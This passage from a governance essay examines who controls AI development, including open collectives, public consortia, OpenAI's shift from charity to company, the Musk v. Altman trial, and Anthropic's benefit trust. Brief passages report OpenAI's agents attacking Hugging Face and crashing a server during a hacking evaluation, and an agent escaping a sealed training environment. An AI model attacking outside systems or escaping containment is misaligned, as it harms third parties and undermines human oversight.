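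The study relies on developers' accounts of their own projects, usually from one person per project. Contributors who had lost an argument or left in frustration might have given a different account. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects. These limitations would probably make the projects look more collaborative than they are, so the finding that small groups kept control is fairly believable.

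The case for central control applies only partly to brain-inspired AI. Language model teams limit participation partly because training runs are expensive and need a lot of planning. Experiments with Monty, a brain-inspired system, are cheap enough for outsiders to run their own before proposing a change. But EleutherAI's main reason for central control is to keep widely used software consistent, and that would apply to Monty too if it became popular.

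Collectives depend heavily on other people's computers. EleutherAI worked with LAION and others on Summit, a publicly funded American supercomputer, and BigScience used the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Without that access, they couldn't have trained their largest models. Collectives also lose people. Masakhane, a grassroots group working on African languages, decided to hire a community manager because volunteers kept leaving when their jobs or lives changed. BigScience largely wound down after releasing its BLOOM model in 2022, though anyone can still download it.

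### Public consortia

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the open language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in 2025. The Swiss government appoints the board that oversees both universities, and public money pays for most of the work. Researchers at these institutions decide what goes into the official model, but anyone can adapt the published version. Citizens have no direct say, but they can vote for politicians who would change the budget, which gives them more influence than users of Astera's or EleutherAI's work have.

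If the government cut the funding, the existing model would remain available, but it might never have a successor. Linåker and colleagues single out the supercomputing centre's role as crucial. A Swiss university could probably replace a few researchers more easily than it could replace a national supercomputer.

Formal agreements can make public institutions less flexible. AI Singapore, which is part of a university, usually needs a contract before it can accept outside work, though its interviewee said partners often contribute far more than they agreed to. The OpenGPT-X grant agreement gave each organisation a specific job, such as evaluation. This makes responsibilities clear, but the partners may find it hard to change direction when the research does. The National Library of Norway, however, has persuaded competing organisations to work together because it has no reason to favour any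 of them.

### Foundations tied to a token

A foundation can also raise money by selling or holding a crypto token, a digital asset that people can trade. SingularityNET, founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, raised $36 million this way in 2017 to build a decentralised market for AI. The Sentient Foundation, a non-profit with ties to a different token, supports open-source general AI. Turner (2026) reports in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* that the foundation will give grants to some developers and researchers and invest in others.

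The foundation chooses whom to fund, and the recipients normally decide which contributions to accept into their own code. A foundation's charter determines who appoints its board. Owning tokens doesn't automatically give anyone a vote on board appointments, although some token projects let holders vote on spending. Votes usually depend on the number of tokens held, so someone with 30% of the tokens voted can outvote thousands of small holders if those holders split their votes. This resembles a company's shareholder vote, and people who are affected by the technology but don't own tokens have no vote.

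Token funding is also unstable. A foundation that spends $20 million a year and holds 100 million tokens at $1 each has enough money for five years. If the price falls to 20 cents, it has enough for one, and selling tokens to pay salaries may push the price down further. The foundation then has a strong reason to make announcements that excite buyers, whether or not the research is ready. A traditional endowment can lose value too, but its managers can spread it across many investments.

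### Reducing dependence on one donor

An endowment is a fund that an organisation invests to cover its costs from the returns. At a typical spending rate of 5% a year, permanently replacing the Gates grant would take about $27 million, and replacing Astera's $100 million a year would take $2 billion. Most small projects can't raise that much and have to keep finding new grants.

OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) describes the difficulty of funding an open source data-cleaning tool. The Sloan Foundation had turned down OpenRefine's initial proposal, and the project thought it was increasingly unlikely to raise the $140,000 to $160,000 a year needed for a general-purpose developer. Funders preferred well-defined technical work with milestones. Brain-inspired AI attracts more excitement than data cleaning, but maintaining Monty also involves a lot of dull, open-ended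 work that few donors will want to fund.

The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models* proposes a much larger solution, a private institute devoted entirely to understanding intelligence. The article, written by a former manager of the MICrONS brain-mapping programme, argues that the map of the adult fly brain almost didn't happen. The map needed images from Janelia, tools from MICrONS and money for analysis from the National Institutes of Health, and nobody had planned to combine them.

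The institute would employ hundreds of scientists and engineers and also pay outside teams. It would start with at least $1 billion and spend perhaps $100 million on each major area, including recordings of whole-brain activity and computer models of thinking that use those recordings. An internal incubator would turn discoveries into companies, and the institute would keep a share of each. The author expects the institute to support itself within ten years.

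The incubator is the weakest part of the plan. MICrONS researchers started 12 companies, whose sales to buyers or investors have so far brought in $350 million. An institute with a 10% stake in each would have received only $35 million, less than the $50 million a $1 billion endowment would earn in a year at 5%. The institute would also have a reason to keep a discovery secret until one of its companies had patented it. The author explains in some detail where the money would come from, but not who would appoint the directors or decide what to publish. Those decisions would matter a great deal if the institute succeeded in modelling how a brain thinks.

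The essay rejects a new government agency because of politics. It also rejects an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, because agreement would probably take decades. But CERN took only about five years from the first proposal in 1949 to its founding in 1954. Governments might find it harder to agree on AI than on particle physics, since the results could be worth far more, but the comparison doesn't show that a public institute is impossible. Astera already has money on the scale the author wanted, but it relies on one person, which a public body would avoid.

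### Directors who can say no

Independent directors are the usual remedy for a founder or donor with too much control. The Allen Institute, a brain research institute created by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen (and separate from Ai2), is a useful comparison for Astera. Allen Institute's *board of directors* lists Allen's sister Jody as chair, alongside people from the University of Chicago, Stanford and the National Academy of Sciences. These outside directors' jobs and reputations don't depend on the Allen family, so they are freer to disagree with it. Neuromatch limits how many terms a director can serve and staggers the terms, so new people join regularly without the whole board changing at once.

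None of this guarantees a good decision. Independent directors may know too little about the research to challenge a founder, and a founder who understands the work better than anyone may deserve to win most arguments. The board is most useful when the founder has a conflict of interest. For example, if Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project disagreed about the patents, Hawkins would have duties to both sides, and the other directors would need to decide without him.

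Pay is harder to fix, because a charity can legally match a company's salaries if they are reasonable for the job, but it can't offer shares. A researcher who chooses the Thousand Brains Project over Flourish gives up a chance of great wealth, so the charity has to attract people with freedom, the chance to publish or a purpose they believe in. When expertise is scarce, losing one or two people can do serious damage. SpeakLeash's interviewee doubted that Poland had many more people who could train a model like Bielik.

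A published decision process gives people outside the organisation some say, but it takes staff time to run. The Thousand Brains Project's *Large Language Model Use* explains that the maintainers are a small team and that AI can write contributions much faster than they can review them. They ask people to write major proposals themselves, because AI-written ones tend to be long and nearly right, which makes mistakes harder to spot. People who will be affected by general AI but don't program have even less say. They can join the forum, but none of the American non-profits described here is known to give them a vote.

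### Can contributors leave with the code?

Anyone unhappy with an open project's leaders can "fork" it by copying the code and developing a separate version. Sometimes the threat of a fork is enough to change how the leaders behave. In 2014, contributors to the programming tool Node.js objected to one company's control of it and started a rival version called io.js. The two merged the next year under a new foundation that gave contributors more say.

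Forking works best when the code is most of what people need, as it is with Monty. A group that forked Monty wouldn't get the charity's money, name or employees, and it would need people who understand the theory well enough to continue the work. A group that forked a language model would also have to pay to train the next version. It might struggle to find contributors, because research cited by Linåker and colleagues shows that users tend to crowd around a new model and then move on to the next.

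A fork can keep a project going if its board sells out, loses interest or goes bankrupt, but it can also override a board that is being careful. If the Thousand Brains Project decided that Monty had become too capable to develop in public, the MIT licence would let contributors who disagreed carry on from the last published version. The board would therefore have to recognise a dangerous result before anyone published it. The project's published rules detail how to change the software but include no procedure for deciding whether a result is too dangerous to publish.

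## What happened when OpenAI's non-profit needed capital?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity that encouraged its researchers to publish their work. By May 2026 it ran a company worth about $852 billion. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. After a reorganisation in October 2025, it held about a quarter of the company's shares. No other AI non-profit has raised nearly as much money, so OpenAI's history is the best evidence on whether a charity can stay in control when investors and employees have billions of dollars at stake. In 2023 its board tried to replace the chief executive and had to take him back within five days. The charity still has real powers, mostly because two state attorneys general insisted on them.

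### The founding promises

When it launched, OpenAI (2015) said it would build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

These promises left a lot of room for secrecy. They encouraged people to publish but didn't require it. The charity's founding certificate said it would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", which let the directors decide when that was, and a later version omits this clause. The announcement also had a safety exception. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the announcement on the day it appeared, and in that copy OpenAI hopes to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible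 safely". On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible".

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk by email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued. The founders seem to have promised the public the benefits of AI, but not necessarily the technology.

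OpenAI became less open in stages. In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, it predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it that November. It described GPT-3 in a 2020 paper but let customers use the model only through a paid service. In 2023 it left the model's design out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition as well as safety. It has since released the weights of some models, such as gpt-oss in 2025, but not those of its best models.

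The need for capital can't explain all of this, because OpenAI published its charter a year before it had a company that investors could put money into. But a developer that sells access to its models has an obvious reason to find safety arguments for secrecy convincing.

### How the profit cap worked

By 2017 the founders had decided that donations wouldn't pay for the computers they needed. They discussed creating a for-profit company but disagreed about whether Musk should control it. Musk, who had donated $38 million, left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI (2019) said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit.

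Investors could make money up to a limit, and anything above the limit belonged to the charity. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion:

| Total return on the $10 million | Investor receives | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
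| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap on investors' returns would take effect only if OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. It did little to discourage ordinary profit-seeking, since an investor who had made 20 times their money would still want more. It was meant to stop a few shareholders from owning most of the wealth that general AI might create.

OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, notes that Altman put the cap in "single digits" in 2021. It also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. If those reports were right and the increases compounded, a cap of 8 times the investment would reach about 50 times after ten years and more than 300 times after twenty, so a long-term investor might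 never have reached it.

The 2019 structure also allowed only a minority of the charity's directors to own a stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of general AI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its work, and wouldn't do so if licensing went against its mission. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion, and OpenAI would have found it very hard to operate without Microsoft's money and computers.

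### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the charity's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two were Altman and Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company.

The directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and the investors had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. If they had left, the non-profit would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Microsoft already had a licence to much of its technology. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley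 and Sutskever left the board.

The crisis is strong evidence that a board can't rely on its legal powers alone, but weaker evidence that profit defeated safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, and that it fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or finances. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, and they might have won if they had prepared their case and found a successor the employees respected.

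### From capped profits to ordinary shares

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a much larger change. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would become a separate organisation that funded work in areas such as health and education. A group of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". But by then it had agreed to leave the charity in control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

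OpenAI had a strong financial reason to reach a settlement. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made $22.5 billion conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The deal closed on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who had opposed the plan, compared the old structure, the proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The main differences are:

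| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | The company's management | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs general AI? | The charity | The company | The company, subject to those powers |
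| What does the charity own? | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which is about 16.6% a year. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

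It is hard to say whether the charity got a good price, because OpenAI never published all the caps on investors' returns. As an example, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion, leaving aside the warrant. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the charity would get $260 billion under the new structure, compared with about $20 billion under the old one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the charity would get $2.6 trillion instead of about $9 trillion. In this example, the new structure is better for the charity if total payouts are below about $1.3 trillion and worse if they are higher. The charity therefore gains a lot if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but it gave up most of its claim in the futures its founders were worried about, where payouts would be far larger.

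### What the Foundation controls now

The Foundation appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. When the deal closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain found that this takes a two-thirds vote and that the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation's 26% opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares have to support it. That percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares to others, because the Foundation's stake shrinks. With a 20% stake, it would be 83%.

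The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model even if the model passes the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings and see its papers.

Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. California's conditions are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The two states' conditions overlap heavily. The most important are:

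- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The company has the same mission as the charity and needs the charity's written approval to change it.
- A second Foundation director, besides Kolter, must stay off the company's board within a year.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of it.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
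- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a reduction in its own rights.

The first condition is unusually strong, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its purpose against shareholders' interests. But it applies only to "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it thinks that phrase covers. Decisions about lobbying, pricing or publishing research could easily fall outside it. The contract that gives the committee its approval right isn't public either.

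The last condition gives California advance notice but no power to veto. The Foundation's powers come from a special class of shares, and the agreement allows the Foundation's board to give them up. If it tried, the attorney general would have three weeks to decide whether to go to court. The company's board also decides which of its own members are independent.

OpenAI kept its charter as the company's statement of principles. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that gets close to general AI first, and to help it instead. This promise directly addresses the racing problem, but Not For Private Gain notes that it isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation.

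### Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued in federal court in August 2024. Donors usually can't enforce a charity's purpose, so he argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust with specific terms. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken those terms and unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping. He asked the court to award up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity, remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, and undo the for-profit structure.

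The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's side argued that OpenAI had promised open source AI and abandoned that promise after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The founding messages were less specific. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 about a "pure play" non-profit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Musk had told him that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

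Neither side looked especially good on the question of control. Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think general AI should be "under the control of any one person", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He and Brockman said Musk had demanded control for himself. Musk's lawyers produced Brockman's private journal, in which he had written that starting a for-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". Brockman also revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Toner and McCauley described their decision to dismiss Altman. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial and remarked on the irony that Musk was building his own for-profit AI company.

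On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue from the alleged breach, or from when he should have known about it. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations ended in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk said the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

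The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, contains answers only to the questions about timing. The verdict therefore doesn't prove that the conversion was lawful or that Musk's accusations are true.

Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge expected him to struggle, because when the deadline passed is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn factual findings. Even if he won on that point, another court would still have to decide whether there was a trust and whether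 anyone had broken it.

### Has the Foundation used its powers?

When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The trial produced some evidence when Kolter testified that his committee had formally asked for delays to models twice, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. But his testimony doesn't show what would happen if the committee blocked a product worth billions for six months, and OpenAI hasn't said which models it delayed or why.

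The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a harder test. In a review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it wasn't required. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack.

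The committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, so the problem probably wasn't a lack of legal power. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. The directors can stop a dangerous test only if an employee tells them about it. Although the charity's committee can halt the company's releases, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the charity a "grantmaking organization".

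In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and later advised the US government on testing AI. He joined the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, which meets the attorneys general's condition.

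In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to supervise, so they would mostly be supervising themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, reports that about two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares. OpenAI has published few details of how it handles such conflicts of interest.

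The Foundation's tax filing listed holdings of $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It had started that year with about $14 million on hand. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks. The Foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its stake, which was worth roughly $200 billion by then, whereas a private foundation would generally have to spend 5%. Much of the delay is understandable, because the Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March and nearly all its wealth is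 in shares of a company that hasn't yet gone public.

OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale. The sale would make the Foundation's stake easier to sell and OpenAI's finances easier to inspect, but many public shareholders would buy purely for the return.

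### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so it never had to turn a charity into a company. It added a check on its investors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. The trust has up to five trustees, who can't own shares in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. One of the first five, Christiano, left in 2024 to work for the US government.

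The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of Anthropic's directors. That number rises over time and as Anthropic raises more money, and Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust elected software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust, on its 2023 terms |
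|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members? | Its existing directors | Anthropic's board at first, then the trustees |
| Which company directors does it choose? | All of them | A growing share, up to a majority |
| Does it profit if the company does well? | Yes, through its shares and warrant | No |
| Can it stop a release itself? | Yes, through its safety committee | No, it can only choose directors who might |
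| Can shareholders weaken it? | They can remove some directors, but can't change its special rights without its consent | Yes, if a large enough majority agrees |

The trustees are more independent than most of the Foundation's directors, because they have no financial interest in Anthropic and don't sit on its board. But their position is less secure. Anthropic's 2023 terms allow a large majority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong, but it could equally well protect investors from trustees who used their powers against investors' interests. The 2023 announcement didn't give the percentages, which determine how easily shareholders could use the rule. Founders and a few large investors might together reach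 67% of votes, but 90% would be almost impossible to reach.

Neither arrangement has been decisively tested, because the overseers have not yet tried to stop something that the executives, employees and investors all badly want. OpenAI's old board came closest to doing this, but it did not succeed.

### Was the non-profit overpowered?

On a pessimistic reading, the charity gave up something it had once called essential each time OpenAI needed money. In 2019 it kept control of management and the right to govern general AI, but after 2025 it had neither. Investors made the 2025 change a condition of their money, and employees had already shown in 2023 that they could overrule the board by threatening to leave. OpenAI's proposal of December 2024 would have taken away nearly all the charity's remaining power, and it was the attorneys general, not the charity's directors, who stopped it.

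On the optimistic reading, a charity without capital would have had nothing important to control. SoftBank's $22.5 billion is more than 500 times Musk's $38 million. If OpenAI had relied on gifts, it would probably have become a respected research group while Google or another company built the leading models, and no charity could have delayed any of them. Instead, the Foundation chooses the directors of one of the most advanced AI companies, can halt its releases and owns shares worth more than any other American charity's assets.

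Both readings are partly right, but the pessimistic one explains more of what happened. The Foundation does have the money and the power to stop a release. But it didn't gain that power by resisting investors, and most of the people who would have to use it also run the company's board. Grants also can't replace control, because the Foundation's health research wouldn't make up for a catastrophe caused by a system the company released. The optimistic reading would be much stronger if the Foundation had its own staff, a board with a majority of Foundation-only directors, and a public record of decisions that cost the company money.

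The Thousand Brains Project needs far less capital than OpenAI did. But the pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023 came from employees who could take jobs elsewhere, and a charity developing brain-inspired AI could face the same pressure even if its research stayed cheap. If its scientists discovered a short learning algorithm that worked, a rich company could hire them away, and they would take their knowledge of it with them.

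## Should private companies control advanced AI?

OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise, so the charity that controlled it gave up much of its control to secure funding. That need for money explains how companies came to own the leading AI models, but it doesn't justify their ownership. The best argument for private ownership is that competing companies divide power that a government would hold alone. This argument works only if someone outside the companies can stop a dangerous project, and in December 2026 Congress was still deciding who should have that authority.

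### The case for private control

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on 2 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Astera's promise of more than $1 billion for brain-inspired AI is very large for a charity, but Anthropic's commitments are nearly 900 times as large. Americans gave about $590 billion to all charitable causes in 2024, the Giving USA Foundation estimates. Anthropic will presumably spread its spending over many years, but donors are very unlikely to provide even a tenth of that amount.

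Governments could cover the cost of developing advanced AI, since the US federal government alone spends about $7 trillion a year. The need for capital rules out a charity like the early OpenAI, but it doesn't rule out public ownership unless politicians would spend the money badly. They might, since they don't lose their own money when they back a bad idea, as investors do. Several companies can also try different approaches at once, while a single government laboratory would probably commit to one plan.

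A company that keeps its weights private can also stop work on a model. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a sealed training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) compares a closed model to a pistol locked in a cabinet and an open one to a pistol left on the table. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, adds that a few large companies are easier for regulators to supervise, and that victims have somebody to hold liable when a model breaks into their systems.

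However, the security around closed models isn't very good. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The delay was responsible, but it also suggests that Anthropic didn't consider its existing security good enough.

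A better argument for private control concerns power. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Customers can leave a company they distrust, employees can join a rival, and a government can prosecute a company it doesn't own. If one state agency built the only advanced AI, the people running it would answer mainly to their own colleagues.

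### Would strong open models end private funding?

This case for private control assumes that investors keep paying. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and let anyone download the weights ten days later. K3 was the largest open-weight model yet, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (CNA, 2026) reports that many companies already preferred cheap Chinese models to more powerful American ones.

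Before K3 appeared, a US government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which would make Americans get a licence to do business with them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. After K3's launch, officials considered procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, instead used K3 to argue for lighter regulation of American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

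By mid-October the administration had still not put the Chinese open-model developers on the list. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that a Commerce Department rule issued in November requires overseas data centres serving Chinese companies to identify who is using their advanced American chips. By early December, Washington had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent American chips, but it had not stopped private American companies from downloading Chinese models.

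Not banning open-weight models was probably the sensible choice. A ban would bind law-abiding companies but not criminals, who could use copies already in circulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and chips are much easier to control than files.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, raised a larger objection to open models. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier AI. If they came to dominate, he thought one probable outcome was "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. His argument seems to run as follows:

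1. A developer recovers the cost of a new model by charging more than it costs to run.
2. When an open model of similar ability appears, any hosting company can offer it at close to the running cost, so the developer has to cut its prices.
3. If this happens too soon, investors lose money and stop paying for new models.
4. Only the state is then left to pay.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until an open model matches it. A six-month lead brings in $12 billion, which covers the development cost, but a four-month lead brings in only $8 billion. Estimates of the real lag vary by about two months. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months, while *On Kimi K3* estimates that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier and most likely six.

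Revenue is better evidence. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when K3 came out. That was about 47% more than in the previous quarter. Growth had slowed from about 144%, but customers hadn't abandoned closed models. A single quarter can't show what happens after several years of strong free competition, though.

The third step also leaves out that open models relying on distillation would slow down too if closed developers spent less. The closed developers' leads would then grow and investing in them would become profitable again, which would limit the effect.

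The fourth step is the weakest. Chip makers and cloud companies gain when models are cheap, so they have a reason to pay for open ones. A government can also fund a model without owning the companies that use it, as Switzerland does with Apertus. Ball's worry is most plausible if China is subsidising its laboratories heavily, because private companies would struggle to compete with a state that didn't need a return. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably contributed to the rise of open models, but doubts that outsiders can tell how much state support the laboratories get.

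Interconnects' *Kimi K3* points out that many people who comment on open models have clear incentives to play them down, and that Ball supports open models personally but works for OpenAI. Some supporters of open models also have a stake in them, such as Nvidia, which would benefit if many small developers bought its chips and none grew large enough to design its own. Even if Ball is right that open models slow investment, anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could see that as an advantage.

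### The case against private control

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Bostrom gives an example of safety work that can't start until a system is nearly finished, and it takes six months. Fourteen days may be enough or far too short, but the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say in the decision. Even people who refuse to buy a model could be harmed by a pandemic or cyberattack that it helps to cause.

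Commercial pressure also makes it hard for private companies to slow or stop development, because they depend on so much capital. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need about 13 years of revenue to cover its $895 billion in commitments, so its plans depend on rapid growth. A company in this position can afford a six-week delay, but a two-year pause might bankrupt it.

A company can also try to shape the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Independent evaluators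 would test the models, and the companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

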